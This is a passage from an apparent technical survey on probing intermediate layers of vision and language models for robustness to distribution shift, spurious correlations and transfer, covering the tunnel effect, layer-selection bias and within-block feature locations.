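On CelebA, the best lower layer beats the penultimate one by about a point when the probe is trained on balanced data (few-shot), and by 26 points when it is trained on the original data (zero-shot). So hair colour can be read from the penultimate layer, but a probe trained on the biased data relies on it only when given a lower layer. Layer 5 alone gives 80.6%. The zero-shot gain is therefore not evidence that upper layers discarded the core feature. It fits better with the memorisation of minority pictures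 described earlier. Part of it may also come from differences in how much each feature varies, which Holstege and colleagues removed by whitening and Uselis and Oh did not.

The gain on Waterbirds needs a different explanation. Layer 7 reached 86.7%, which accounts for nearly the whole gain over the 79.4% of layer 8, the penultimate layer. Layer 8 is layer 7 averaged over its 49 positions, so a probe on layer 7 can copy any probe on layer 8 by using the same weights at every position. If the network has memorised its minority pictures, a linear probe can read the result from either layer, so memorisation doesn't obviously predict a gain here. But a probe on layer 7 can also weight positions separately. If the birds are usually near the middle of the picture, it could learn to rely less on the edges, where there is only background. This is a guess, but one could easily test it by averaging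 each layer over its positions before fitting the probe. If the gain then disappears on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, the two gains have different causes.

On MultiCelebA, using the lower layer more than doubles worst-group accuracy, but only to 46.0%, far below the 76.4% that the penultimate layer reaches with balanced data. Images in MultiCelebA, like those in UrbanCars, contain several shortcuts, so more features can mislead the classifier.

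Even refitting the classifier on the penultimate layer gives a surprising gain over ordinary training, since both use the same training images. Uselis and Oh note this gain but don't explain it. It seems to conflict with Hill and colleagues, who found no gain from refitting the last layer on data with the training set's group balance. The difference is likely due to tuning. Hill and colleagues refitted without explicit regularisation, while Uselis and Oh chose among nine settings by accuracy on shifted validation data, and a strong penalty can stop the probe from using weak shortcut signals.

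Gains were smaller on datasets without group structure. Uselis and Oh tested seven networks on CIFAR-10C, including a vision transformer and several kinds of convolutional network, and the best layer improved mean accuracy by 2 to 5 points in all of them. On CIFAR-100C, the gain was 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 point for a vision transformer. On coloured MNIST, the gain was 7 points.

Accuracy on unshifted data generally rose with depth and was highest at or near the penultimate layer. Using a lower layer therefore improves accuracy on shifted data but usually reduces it on unshifted data, and someone who expects a mixture of the two would have to weigh the gain against the loss.

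### Style shifts on ImageNet

The ImageNet tests are the closest to how people use large image classifiers, and they show the smallest gains. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, as in the test for shape bias, and silhouettes show only a filled outline. The cue-conflict and silhouette tests use 16 broad classes, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use 200 each.

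Uselis and Oh trained the probes on ordinary ImageNet photographs, for several ResNets, a DenseNet, a ConvNeXt and two kinds of transformer. Averaged over these networks, the best intermediate layer beat the penultimate one by about 2 points on cue-conflict and silhouette, 0.91 on ImageNet-A and 0.34 on ImageNet-R. They suggest that cue-conflict and silhouette gain more because their classes are broad and the model has to rely on shape. That may be so, but the gains are small enough that how they chose the layer could matter.

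### The layer-selection problem

Suppose seven layers are equally accurate, and each measurement of a layer's accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the seven measurements is on average 1.35 points above the true accuracy, while the penultimate layer's single measurement is right on average. The "best layer" therefore appears, on average, 1.35 points better than the penultimate layer even though the two are equally accurate.

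In practice, researchers test all layers on the same pictures, so the sampling errors in the layers' measured accuracies are correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$, the apparent gain shrinks to $1.35\sqrt{1-\rho}$ points, which is 0.6 for $\rho = 0.8$. Averaging over many datasets or networks doesn't remove the bias if researchers pick the best layer separately for each one, because the bias is always positive.

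The bias arises only from picking the best layer and reporting its accuracy on the same data. Uselis and Oh say in their appendix that they did this for the few-shot comparison with all the shifted data, where they wanted an upper limit for each layer, and for all the ImageNet variants, whose test sets they considered too small to split. If seven layers were equally accurate, independent errors of about 0.25, 0.67 and 1.5 points would be enough to produce gains of 0.34, 0.91 and 2 points. The ImageNet results are therefore compatible with no real advantage for lower layers, although they suggest that some lower layer is about as good as the penultimate one.

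Most of the larger few-shot gains are too big to come from layer selection alone. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pictures has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For one CIFAR corruption, with 5,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 70%, that is 0.65 points, so choosing among seven equally accurate layers would add at most about 0.9 points. The gains of 16.8 points on coloured MNIST and 6.3 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10C are much larger. In the appendix, which reports each layer's accuracy separately, layer 6 of the ResNet-18 beats the penultimate layer by 5.4 points. But the gains of 1.1 and 1.3 points for vision transformers, and 1.6 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100C, are not much larger than selection alone could produce.

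The few-shot gain on MultiCelebA is harder to judge because it is 6.3 points in the main text but 3.2 in the appendix's comparison with other methods. In that comparison, Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the probe's training images rather than the test set, which may explain some of the difference.

The zero-shot gains of 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 26.0 on CelebA and 25.2 on MultiCelebA don't have this bias, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer on the validation set and measured accuracy on a separate test set. But choosing a layer required labelled pictures from the shifted distribution, and according to the appendix, these were the same pictures used to train the probes in the few-shot setting. Anyone who has them can instead run DFR, which did better on all three datasets. Uselis and Oh claim in the abstract that zero-shot results from earlier layers approach few-shot last-layer retraining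 "in many cases". The gap is 6 to 7 points on two of these datasets and 30 points on the third.

The zero-shot results are still evidence about the representations, because the probe never trains on shifted data. They would also be useful in practice if a few shifted labels were enough to choose a layer. This is plausible, since choosing one of seven layers should take less data than fitting 2,048 weights. They would be even more useful if one could choose the layer without any shifted labels.

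One option is to use the layer that worked best on a similar dataset. Uselis and Oh tested this with a ResNet-18 by comparing layers 3 to 8 on the same corruption in CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C. Layers that did well on one dataset tended to do reasonably well on the other, but the best layer was often different. If the best layer changes even between two datasets of small photographs with the same corruption, it seems hard to choose one in advance for a new problem.

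Another option is to always use the layer just below the penultimate one, which for a ResNet means skipping the final averaging. Uselis and Oh report that this layer does better than the penultimate layer on all their datasets, with and without shifted data for the probe. The rule would have gained 7.3 points on Waterbirds with original data, but only 0.1 with balanced data, and about 0.5 and 1.0 points in the few-shot tests on CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C. However, for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100C, the lower layer was 0.2 points worse.

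*Mysteries of the Deep*, a NeurIPS paper, picks layers using an entropy criterion that requires no training or shifted data, but it uses them to detect images from outside the original distribution, not to classify them. Combining the chosen layers improved detection by up to 10% over earlier methods that need no training. A layer that makes unfamiliar images stand out isn't necessarily one whose features still classify them. It could well be less useful for classification, since a robust representation should change little under the shift.

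### Do intermediate features move less?

Uselis and Oh tested their hypothesis that intermediate representations change less under shift with the sensitivity score mentioned earlier, which compares distances. Let $P_g$ be the probe-training pictures of group $g$ and $T_g$ the test pictures of the same group. The distance between two sets at layer $l$ is the mean squared distance over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{dist}_l(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|D_1||D_2|}\sum_{i,j} \lVert r_l(x_i) - r_l(x'_j)\rVert^2$$

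The sensitivity score is

$$\mathrm{sens}_l = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}_l(P_g, T_g)}{\mathrm{dist}_l(P_g, P_g)}\,\right|$$

A score of 0 means that test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. On MultiCelebA, as on CelebA, minority groups scored much higher at the penultimate layer than at lower layers.

A little algebra shows what the score responds to. Let $V$ be the spread of the training pictures around their mean, $V'$ the spread of the test pictures around theirs, and $\Delta$ the distance between the two means. The average squared distance between two independent points is the sum of their spreads and the squared distance between their means, so

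$$\mathrm{sens}_l = \frac{\left|\,V' - V + \Delta^2\,\right|}{2V}$$

The score can be 1.5 even when the training and test means are equal, if the training pictures cluster more tightly ($V = 1$, $V' = 4$). It can also be 0 when the mean has moved, if the test pictures are less spread out ($V = 4$, $V' = 2$, $\Delta^2 = 2$). Nor does the score depend on the direction of the shift, so a shift along a direction that doesn't affect the probe's output counts as much as an equally large one that changes every prediction.

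A more basic difficulty with Waterbirds and CelebA is that the shift changes how common each group is, while the score compares pictures within one group. Pictures of blond men in the CelebA test set are no different in kind from those in the training set, so a high score for that group reflects the difference between pictures the network trained on and pictures it didn't, rather than a reaction to the shift. The result is therefore good evidence that the penultimate layer overfits minority pictures, but not that it is sensitive to new conditions. The corrupted CIFAR pictures do differ in kind from the originals, and Uselis and Oh found lower scores at intermediate layers there too.

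They also compared the representations of original and shifted pictures one number at a time. They sorted each number's values for the two sets of pictures into 40 bins and computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two histograms. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap. Intermediate layers again generally had lower distances, and on the CIFAR datasets, layers with higher distances had lower accuracy.

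The samples for the group datasets were small, with 67 pictures per group for Waterbirds and 40 for MultiCelebA. Two samples of 67 pictures from the same distribution would differ by about 0.42 on average if the values were spread evenly over the 40 bins, and by less if most values fell into a few bins. So some of the difference between layers may only reflect how their values are spread over the bins. This hardly matters for the CIFAR comparison, which used 10,000 pictures.

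A layer that loses less accuracy under shift isn't necessarily more accurate. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests small networks that classify sounds from one or five examples per class, with background noise as the shortcut. When the backgrounds changed, accuracy fell by about 10 points at the final layer. With one example per class, it fell by only 0.07 to 3.18 points at the intermediate stages of a 12-layer ResNet. But those stages were worse at telling the classes apart, so they had less accuracy to lose. The effect of the background was already present after the first convolutional stage.

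### Vision transformers

Vision transformers gained little in the few-shot tests. One possible reason is that their layers are similar to one another, as Raghu and colleagues found. Another may be their training. The transformers that Uselis and Oh tested on CIFAR and coloured MNIST were trained on those same tasks, whereas most transformers in current use were trained on much larger and more general datasets.

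In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the output of each block of a vision transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They used 11 datasets, five of them corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. In the pretrained network, probes on the last blocks did worse as the data departed further from the pretraining data. After the whole network was fine-tuned on each dataset, the last block gave the best results. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of data, so "shift" here means distance from the pretraining data, and the results don't show what happens when corruption appears only at test time.

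Training on the task can't fully explain the small gains, because the ResNets that Uselis and Oh tested were also trained on the task and still gained 6.3 points on CIFAR-10C. The architecture probably matters too.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran a test closer to the zero-shot setting. They used clean CIFAR-10 images to train classifiers on the features of 15 frozen transformers (22 million to 7 billion weights), then tested the classifiers on five kinds of corruption at three strengths. As the corruption got stronger, the gain from taking features at the best location grew, and that location moved towards earlier blocks. None of the transformers had been tuned on CIFAR-10, so the result supports Uselis and Oh in a setting where their own transformer experiments couldn't.

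However, a "location" in that study is one of eight places inside a block, such as the output of the attention step, so a transformer with 24 blocks has 192 locations. If all 192 were equally accurate and their measurement errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be expected to exceed the true accuracy by about 2.7 standard deviations of the error, twice the figure for seven layers. The errors are surely far from independent, but the risk of overstating the gain is still greater than with seven layers. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues call these results oracle gains and upper bounds, because finding the best location requires the test accuracies.

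They therefore also looked for a fixed location that needs no search. For vision models, they found one in the last block, at the point where the feedforward network has expanded the vector to several times its normal length. Over 18 datasets, most of them involving new classes, this location recovered 42% of the oracle gain on average. Using normal block outputs and choosing the best block for each dataset with the help of test data recovered only 32%. So the location within a block can matter more than the block's depth.

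The fixed location helped much less on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the last block's normal output, for networks with 307 million weights. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, and AIMv2 learned by predicting the parts of an image in sequence.

| Network | Contrast: fixed / best | Motion blur: fixed / best | Speckle noise: fixed / best |
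|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained on labels | −0.5 / +1.4 | +1.2 / +2.7 | +0.2 / +3.5 |
| DINOv2 | 0.0 / +0.4 | +0.7 / +1.9 | +0.6 / +2.0 |
| AIMv2 | +0.8 / +0.8 | +0.2 / +0.9 | −0.2 / +4.4 |
| DINOv3 | −0.1 / +0.1 | −0.4 / 0.0 | −0.1 / +0.5 |

Averaged over the twelve cases, the fixed location gained 0.2 points and the best one about 1.6. DINOv3, which was pretrained on the most data, gained almost nothing from any location. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues found across all their datasets that networks with more pretraining gained less. They suggest that extensive pretraining leaves fewer pictures unfamiliar, but caution that the networks also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality, so the comparison can't show that the amount of pretraining causes the difference.

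## Where accuracy peaks in the network when it is transferred to other datasets

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues used 18 datasets, most of which test transfer because they have their own classes, such as aircraft models or flower species. The new probe at each layer is usually trained and tested on images from the same dataset. Shortcuts that work in training therefore also work in testing, so these experiments do not test robustness to spurious correlations. They show whether the upper layers still hold features that the original labels did not require.

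### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) proposed that sufficiently large image classifiers split into two parts during training. The lower layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The layers above, which they call the tunnel, compress the representation and add little accuracy. They place the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe for the original classes reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel started at layer 7 of a 19-layer VGG, layer 20 of a ResNet-34 and layer 4 of a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers.

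They measure compression by numerical rank. Take the covariance matrix of a layer's representation and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values, which are the variances along uncorrelated directions. The numerical rank counts the directions whose variance exceeds a thousandth of the largest:

$$\text{rank} = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i > 10^{-3}\,\sigma_1 \,\}$$

If the variances are 100, 20, 0.5 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.1 and the rank is 3. In the VGG and the fully connected network, the rank fell across the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This drop appeared within the first few dozen training steps. The final rank is close to what neural collapse would produce, since ten class means span at most nine directions around their common centre.

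Masarczyk and colleagues then fitted probes at each layer of these networks to ten classes from CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the new classes fell in the tunnel, closely following the rank, and in most experiments the best layer was the last one before the tunnel. The tunnel layers hardly changed accuracy on the original classes. This would be expected if the tunnel removes differences between pictures of the same class. A CIFAR-10 network can represent all trucks alike and still classify them correctly, but a probe needs finer details to tell new kinds of vehicle apart.

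The rank is a cruder measure than the accuracy. It leaves out any direction whose standard deviation is less than about 1/32 of the largest, yet a probe with large enough weights could still read that direction. Holstege and colleagues showed with whitening that an ordinary probe may ignore low-variance directions that hold useful features. Some of the accuracy lost in the tunnel could therefore come from features that are still there but need large weights to read. Masarczyk and colleagues don't separate this loss from the loss caused by features that are gone.

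Adding layers to the fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but left the extractor the same size. Training on more classes made the tunnel start later, whereas training on more pictures made little difference. For example, the VGG's tunnel began at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which each have ten classes, although CINIC-10 has several times as many training pictures.

The tunnel's weights change little during training, but when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their starting values, the network's accuracy dropped badly. Researchers disagree about how much the tunnel learns about a particular task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on half the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half, and found that they could swap the tunnels from the two stages without hurting performance.

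### What strengthens and weakens the effect

All these networks were trained on 32-by-32-pixel images with at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect depends on choices like these. They trained 64 networks (VGGs, ResNets and small vision transformers), mostly on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted probes at every layer to the original dataset and eight others.

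They first changed the definition. In one VGG trained on small pictures, probes for the original classes reached 95% of their final accuracy only at layer 14, but accuracy on the other datasets had been falling since layer 9. They therefore measured the effect on the new datasets directly. If $a_m$ is the accuracy at the best layer and $a_p$ the accuracy at the penultimate one, the share retained is

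$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

A value of 100 means that no layer is more accurate than the penultimate one. Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and four retained 95% or more.

To isolate one variable at a time, Harun and colleagues compared networks that differed in that variable but matched in the others:

| Change | Share retained before | Share retained after |
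|---|---|---|
| training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 35.8% | 73.4% |
| adding random crops and flips during training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| raising the resolution from 32 to 224 pixels | 68.6% | 78.4% |
| shrinking the grid of positions later in a VGG | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| deepening a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, all the same size, so the jump between them comes from the number of classes. Harun and colleagues confirmed this by dividing 10,000 ImageNet images into 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes weakened the tunnel a great deal, while adding images to a fixed set of 100 classes weakened it much less. This agrees with Masarczyk and colleagues and fits the idea that a network compresses its features as far as it can while still telling its classes apart.

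The effects of the other variables are less clear. Higher resolution helped on average, but a small vision transformer trained without crops and flips retained 95.3% at 32 pixels and only 63.6% at 224. The share retained is also a poor guide to how good a network is, because a network whose layers are all poor has no better lower layer to lose accuracy from. That same transformer at 32 pixels averaged only 32.3% accuracy on the new datasets, while an 11-layer VGG that retained 87.3% averaged 40.9%.

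Harun and colleagues also repeated the tunnel swap with a ResNet-18 trained on one half of ImageNet-100 and then the other. With 32-pixel images, putting the second task's upper layers on top of the first task's lower ones cut accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6%. In this larger setting, the upper layers had learned something specific to their classes, which contradicts the earlier result on CIFAR-10.

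They revise the hypothesis to say that more diverse training data lengthens the extractor, and that enough diversity eliminates the tunnel. This matches their data, but without an independent measure of diversity the hypothesis is hard to refute, because any tunnel could be attributed to data that wasn't diverse enough.

### Networks trained on all of ImageNet

Harun and colleagues then examined eight public networks trained on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The table shows five of them. SwAV and DINO are self-supervised methods, which first train the network without labels.

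| Network | Share retained, average of 8 datasets | Aircraft | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 82.0% | 37.3% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 86.2% | 58.1% | 83.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained with labels | 95.9% | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 96.2% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

The three networks left out also retained more than 95% on average. Harun and colleagues conclude that most widely used ImageNet networks have no tunnel and that ResNet-50 has a weak one, although 82% and 86% count as medium on their own scale.

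This exception matters because much of the work on spurious correlations uses ResNet-50. On the aircraft dataset, which has 100 fine-grained categories, the penultimate layer of the ResNet-50 trained with labels reached 17.2% accuracy. Dividing that by the share of the best layer's accuracy it retained gives about 46% for the best layer. On flowers, the corresponding figures are 60% and 91%. On CIFAR-100 and on STL-10, whose ten classes are everyday animals and vehicles, the penultimate layer lost less than 1% of the best layer's accuracy. So the losses are largest where the new classes depend on distinctions that ImageNet's labels mostly ignore, such as those between similar aircraft.

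Unlike the other seven tests, ImageNet-R keeps the labels the same for these eight networks and changes only the style. Fitting a probe to labelled ImageNet-R pictures is close to what Uselis and Oh call the few-shot setting. The best layer beat the penultimate one by 7 points in the ResNet-50 trained with SwAV, about 4 points in the ResNet-50 trained with labels (51.1% against 47.0%), 2.4 points in the ViT-B trained with labels and 1.2 points in the ConvNeXt. There was no gain with DINO. Choosing the best of some fifty layers on 6,000 test pictures could account for perhaps 1.5 points, so only the ResNet-50 gains clearly exceed this. These results don't involve a shortcut either, but they suggest that the ResNet-50 loses some features that its own classes could use, though far fewer than it loses for aircraft.

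### Autoregressive training or unfamiliar data

Researchers also disagree about where accuracy peaks in models that are pretrained once and reused for many tasks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers of language models often do better than the final layer. According to Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, they also tested vision models and found that accuracy rose towards the final layers in every model except AIM. AIM was the only model in the comparison with autoregressive training, which teaches a model to predict each piece of its input from the pieces before it. Skean and colleagues concluded that this kind of training is why intermediate layers do better.

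In vision, however, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Perception Encoder* that their contrastively trained models had their best representations at intermediate layers. Contrastive training teaches a model to give matching inputs similar vectors and mismatched inputs different ones. Autoregressive training therefore can't be necessary for the best representations to occur before the output layer.

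Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of test data. Skean and colleagues tested their vision models only on ImageNet, which was in most of those models' pretraining data. Whatever the training method, a final layer might do well on pictures like those it trained on and badly on others. To check this, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues took the 86-million-weight vision transformer described in the previous section and compared datasets at increasing distance from its pretraining data. They couldn't measure that distance directly, so they used the network's accuracy after fine-tuning on each dataset. When Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues repeated the experiment, this accuracy was 99.2% on flowers, 99.0% on CIFAR-10, 97.2% on CIFAR-10 pictures with reduced contrast and 89.6% on pictures with speckle noise.

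The last blocks did worse as this accuracy dropped but did best after fine-tuning. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues therefore call distribution shift the main cause of the decline in deeper layers.

That claim goes somewhat beyond the experiment. Fine-tuning accuracy is lower on speckled pictures partly because noise destroys detail and partly because there are only 8,000 of them to train on, compared with 50,000 clean ones. Fine-tuning also both shows the network new pictures and teaches it to separate the same classes that the probe must then separate, and the second effect alone could improve the last block. Continuing the pretraining on the new pictures without their labels, then probing every block again, would distinguish these explanations.

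The larger study gives better evidence against the autoregressive explanation. Its 15 vision models come from four families, one of which, AIMv2, is autoregressive. If this training method caused the effect, AIMv2 should gain the most from using a location other than the last block's output. Among the versions with 307 million weights, the best location beat the last block's output by an average of 1.8 points in AIMv2, 1.7 in DINOv3, 2.4 in DINOv2 and 4.4 in the ordinary ViT, which learned from labels. The comparison isn't exact, because AIMv2 is a successor to the AIM model that Skean and colleagues tested and also learned to generate text. But autoregressive training evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain in vision models.

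### Losses inside a block

Depth is only one way to choose a representation. Inside a transformer block, the feedforward step takes each vector $x$, rescaled, and computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector to several times its length, $\sigma$ pushes most of the negative values close to zero, and $W_2$ compresses the result back to the original length. The shortcut then adds this result to the step's input. Researchers normally probe only this sum, which is the block's output.

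Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues fitted probes at eight points in every block of their transformer. The table shows accuracy at the best block for four of these points.

| Dataset | Block output | Rescaled vector $x$ | Expanded vector $\sigma(W_1 x)$ | Compressed vector $\mathrm{FFN}(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6% | 96.6% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.2% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
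| CIFAR-10, low contrast | 78.0% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.8% | 67.8% | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.8% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 28.5% |

The expanded vector gave the best accuracy on 7 of the 11 datasets, all 7 of which contain corrupted or drawn pictures, and the worst on three easy ones. The compressed vector was worst on the other eight. The compressed vector, $\mathrm{FFN}(x)$, is a linear function of the expanded one, so a probe on the expanded vector can copy any probe on the compressed one, but not the reverse. The single matrix multiplication that compresses the vector therefore reduces accuracy by up to 10 points. The expanded vector can still be less accurate in practice, as it is on CIFAR-10, because a probe with four times as many weights can overfit.

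In the study of 15 models, the expanded vector was the best location in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while the ordinary block output was best in 5.9%. The expanded vector's larger size doesn't explain this advantage by itself, because the vector $W_1 x$, which has the same length but hasn't yet passed through $\sigma$, was best in only 0.4%. $W_1 x$ is a linear function of $x$, so it gives a linear probe no new decision boundaries.

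Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches before fitting the linear probe. Because $\sigma$ is applied before this averaging, the expanded vector keeps some information about individual patches that ordinary averaging cancels. Suppose that one number is $+1$ in half the patches of a picture and $-1$ in the other half, and that in another picture it is 0 everywhere. Both averages are 0. Setting negative values to zero first makes the averages 0.5 and 0, so a linear probe can tell the pictures apart.

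Part of the apparent loss of accuracy with depth therefore occurs within the final block. In the vision models, accuracy peaked most often at that block's expanded vector, and in those cases going lower gained nothing. This is why using that vector in every model recovered more of the available gain (42%) than choosing the best block output for each dataset (32%). Choosing the best block and using its expanded vector recovered 78%, but this choice relied on the test accuracies.

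Even so, the rule beat the ordinary choice in only 63.7% of the 270 cases, and it fails for some networks. In the 86-million-weight ViT, the expanded vector performed well in the middle blocks but much worse in the final ones. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues found this pattern when they probed the class token, and Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues found it when they averaged the patches, so it seems to come from the network itself rather than from how they read its features.

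### Transfer difficulty and the amount of pretraining

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues define a dataset's transfer difficulty as the error of probes on the last block's output, averaged over all 15 models. Across the 18 datasets, the gain from probing the best location was larger for more difficult datasets (rank correlation 0.87). They take this as evidence that the choice of location matters more the further the new data is from the pretraining data.

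The correlation is partly built into the measure. If the error is 2 points, no location can gain more than 2 points, whereas an error of 50 leaves plenty of room. Averaging the published results for the four networks with 307 million weights gives a different picture once one divides the gain by the error:

| Dataset | Error, last block's output | Gain at best location | Share of errors removed |
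|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 2.7% | 1.2 points | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 0.4 points | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 18.9% | 2.6 points | 14% |
| Aircraft | 31.8% | 5.2 points | 16% |
| Quickdraw (quick line drawings) | 43.8% | 6.6 points | 15% |
| Infographics | 56.4% | 4.5 points | 8% |
| RxRx1 (microscope pictures of cells) | 95.7% | 4.4 points | 5% |

By this measure, the best location helps least on the hardest datasets. That summary is also unfair, because no probe on these networks could probably fix many of the errors on a dataset like RxRx1. The safest reading is that harder datasets leave more accuracy to gain, with no sign that the network loses a larger fraction of the information it could have used.

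The controlled corruption test in the previous section is more convincing on this point because the best location also moved to earlier blocks. More room for improvement would explain a larger gain but not this shift.

Two of the 18 datasets come from WILDS, a collection built around natural shifts between training and test data. One of them, iWildCam, contains pictures of animals from automatic cameras, and the shift is to cameras in new places. Its gains bear more directly on robustness than those on flowers or aircraft, because the classes stay the same. On iWildCam, the expanded vector of the last block scored higher than the ordinary output by 3.5 points in the ViT, 2.1 in DINOv2 and 5.8 in DINOv3, but 0.3 points lower in AIMv2. In DINOv3, it was the best location, so none of the improvement came from reading a lower layer.

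How closely the gains follow the amount of pretraining depends on how one counts it. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues counted tokens, the patch vectors (and a few extra ones) that a network processes during pretraining:

| Family | Tokens seen | Pictures seen | Share of errors removed at best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.25 trillion | 1.3 billion | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 | 1.75 trillion | 1.9 billion | 12.1% |
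| AIMv2 | 3.15 trillion | 12.3 billion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | 3.90 trillion | 4.1 billion | 7.6% |

Across the four model families, the gain shrinks consistently as the number of training tokens rises. The pattern doesn't hold for the number of images, because AIMv2 was trained on three times as many as DINOv3 and still gained more. The DINO methods cut every image into ten overlapping crops, which multiplies the tokens without adding new scenes. Four families are too few to tell which count matters. Network size had no significant effect.

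This result agrees with the finding by Harun and colleagues that transformers and ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet have little or no tunnel. It also suggests that users of current vision models would gain less from reading lower layers than results from CIFAR networks imply. For DINOv3, reading the best of many locations removes about one error in thirteen, but a user would have to find that location first.

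### Language models

Intermediate layers help more reliably in language models. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues probed nine language models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages, such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news article. They trained each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per label. As with the vision datasets, the probe's training and test texts came from the same task, so these results measure transfer and don't test reliance on shortcuts.

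In all nine models, accuracy was 2.0 to 4.1 points higher at the best location than at the last block's output. Unlike in the vision models, changing depth usually helped more than changing the point within the block, and changing both helped most. The best depth was 50% to 70% of the way up, and in all but one model the best point was the rescaled vector $x$ that enters the feedforward step. They therefore proposed reading that vector at 60% depth. The table gives the change from the last block's output, in percentage points.

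| Model | Accuracy, last block's output | Block output at 60% depth | Rescaled vector at 60% depth | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

For language, the fixed rule recovered 86% of the available gain on average, and it beat the last block's output in 77.8% of cases on individual tasks. The 86% is about twice what the fixed rule for vision recovered, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The vision rule was compared with the best location for each dataset, while the language rule was compared with the single location that had the highest average over all 24 tasks, which is easier for a fixed rule to match. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues also chose the 60%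 figure after looking at these same nine models and 24 tasks, so the rule still needs a test on new ones.

Moving to 60% depth without changing the point within the block gained only about 0.5 points on average over the nine models, so most of the improvement came from using the rescaled vector. Rescaling adds no information. It divides each word's vector by its own typical size and multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor, which makes features that were small beside a few very large ones easier for a penalised probe to use. The vision experiments standardised every feature before fitting the probe, and the rescaled vector won only 9.3% of the time in them. The description of the language protocol mentions no such step and limits fitting to 100 iterations. Much of the gain in language models may therefore have the same source as the gain Holstege and colleagues got from whitening.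 Standardising the block outputs and refitting the language probes would test this with little compute.

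## Methods that use features from several layers

A classifier that uses a single lower layer needs the right one, and in vision models the right layer depends on the dataset. A classifier that uses all layers avoids this choice, and it can combine lower-layer features with features that only become usable in higher layers. But the blocks of a ResNet-50 output well over a million numbers per image, and a linear classifier with that many weights can overfit a small training set. The methods below differ mainly in how they limit overfitting.

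### Head2Toe: selecting features from every layer

Fine-tuning, which continues training all of a pretrained network's weights on a new task, usually beats a linear probe on the penultimate layer, even when the new task has few training images. This is surprising, since a small dataset shouldn't be enough to learn new features. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) conjectured that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features in the lower layers available to the classifier.

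An approximation shows why this could be true. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $h_i$ the activation of unit $i$, and $z_j$ the total input to unit $j$. If fine-tuning changes each weight by only a small amount $\Delta w_{ij}$, the network's new output is roughly

$$F(x; w^*) \approx F(x; w) + \sum_{i,j} h_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\, \Delta w_{ij} = F(x; w) + \sum_i h_i\, c_i(x)$$

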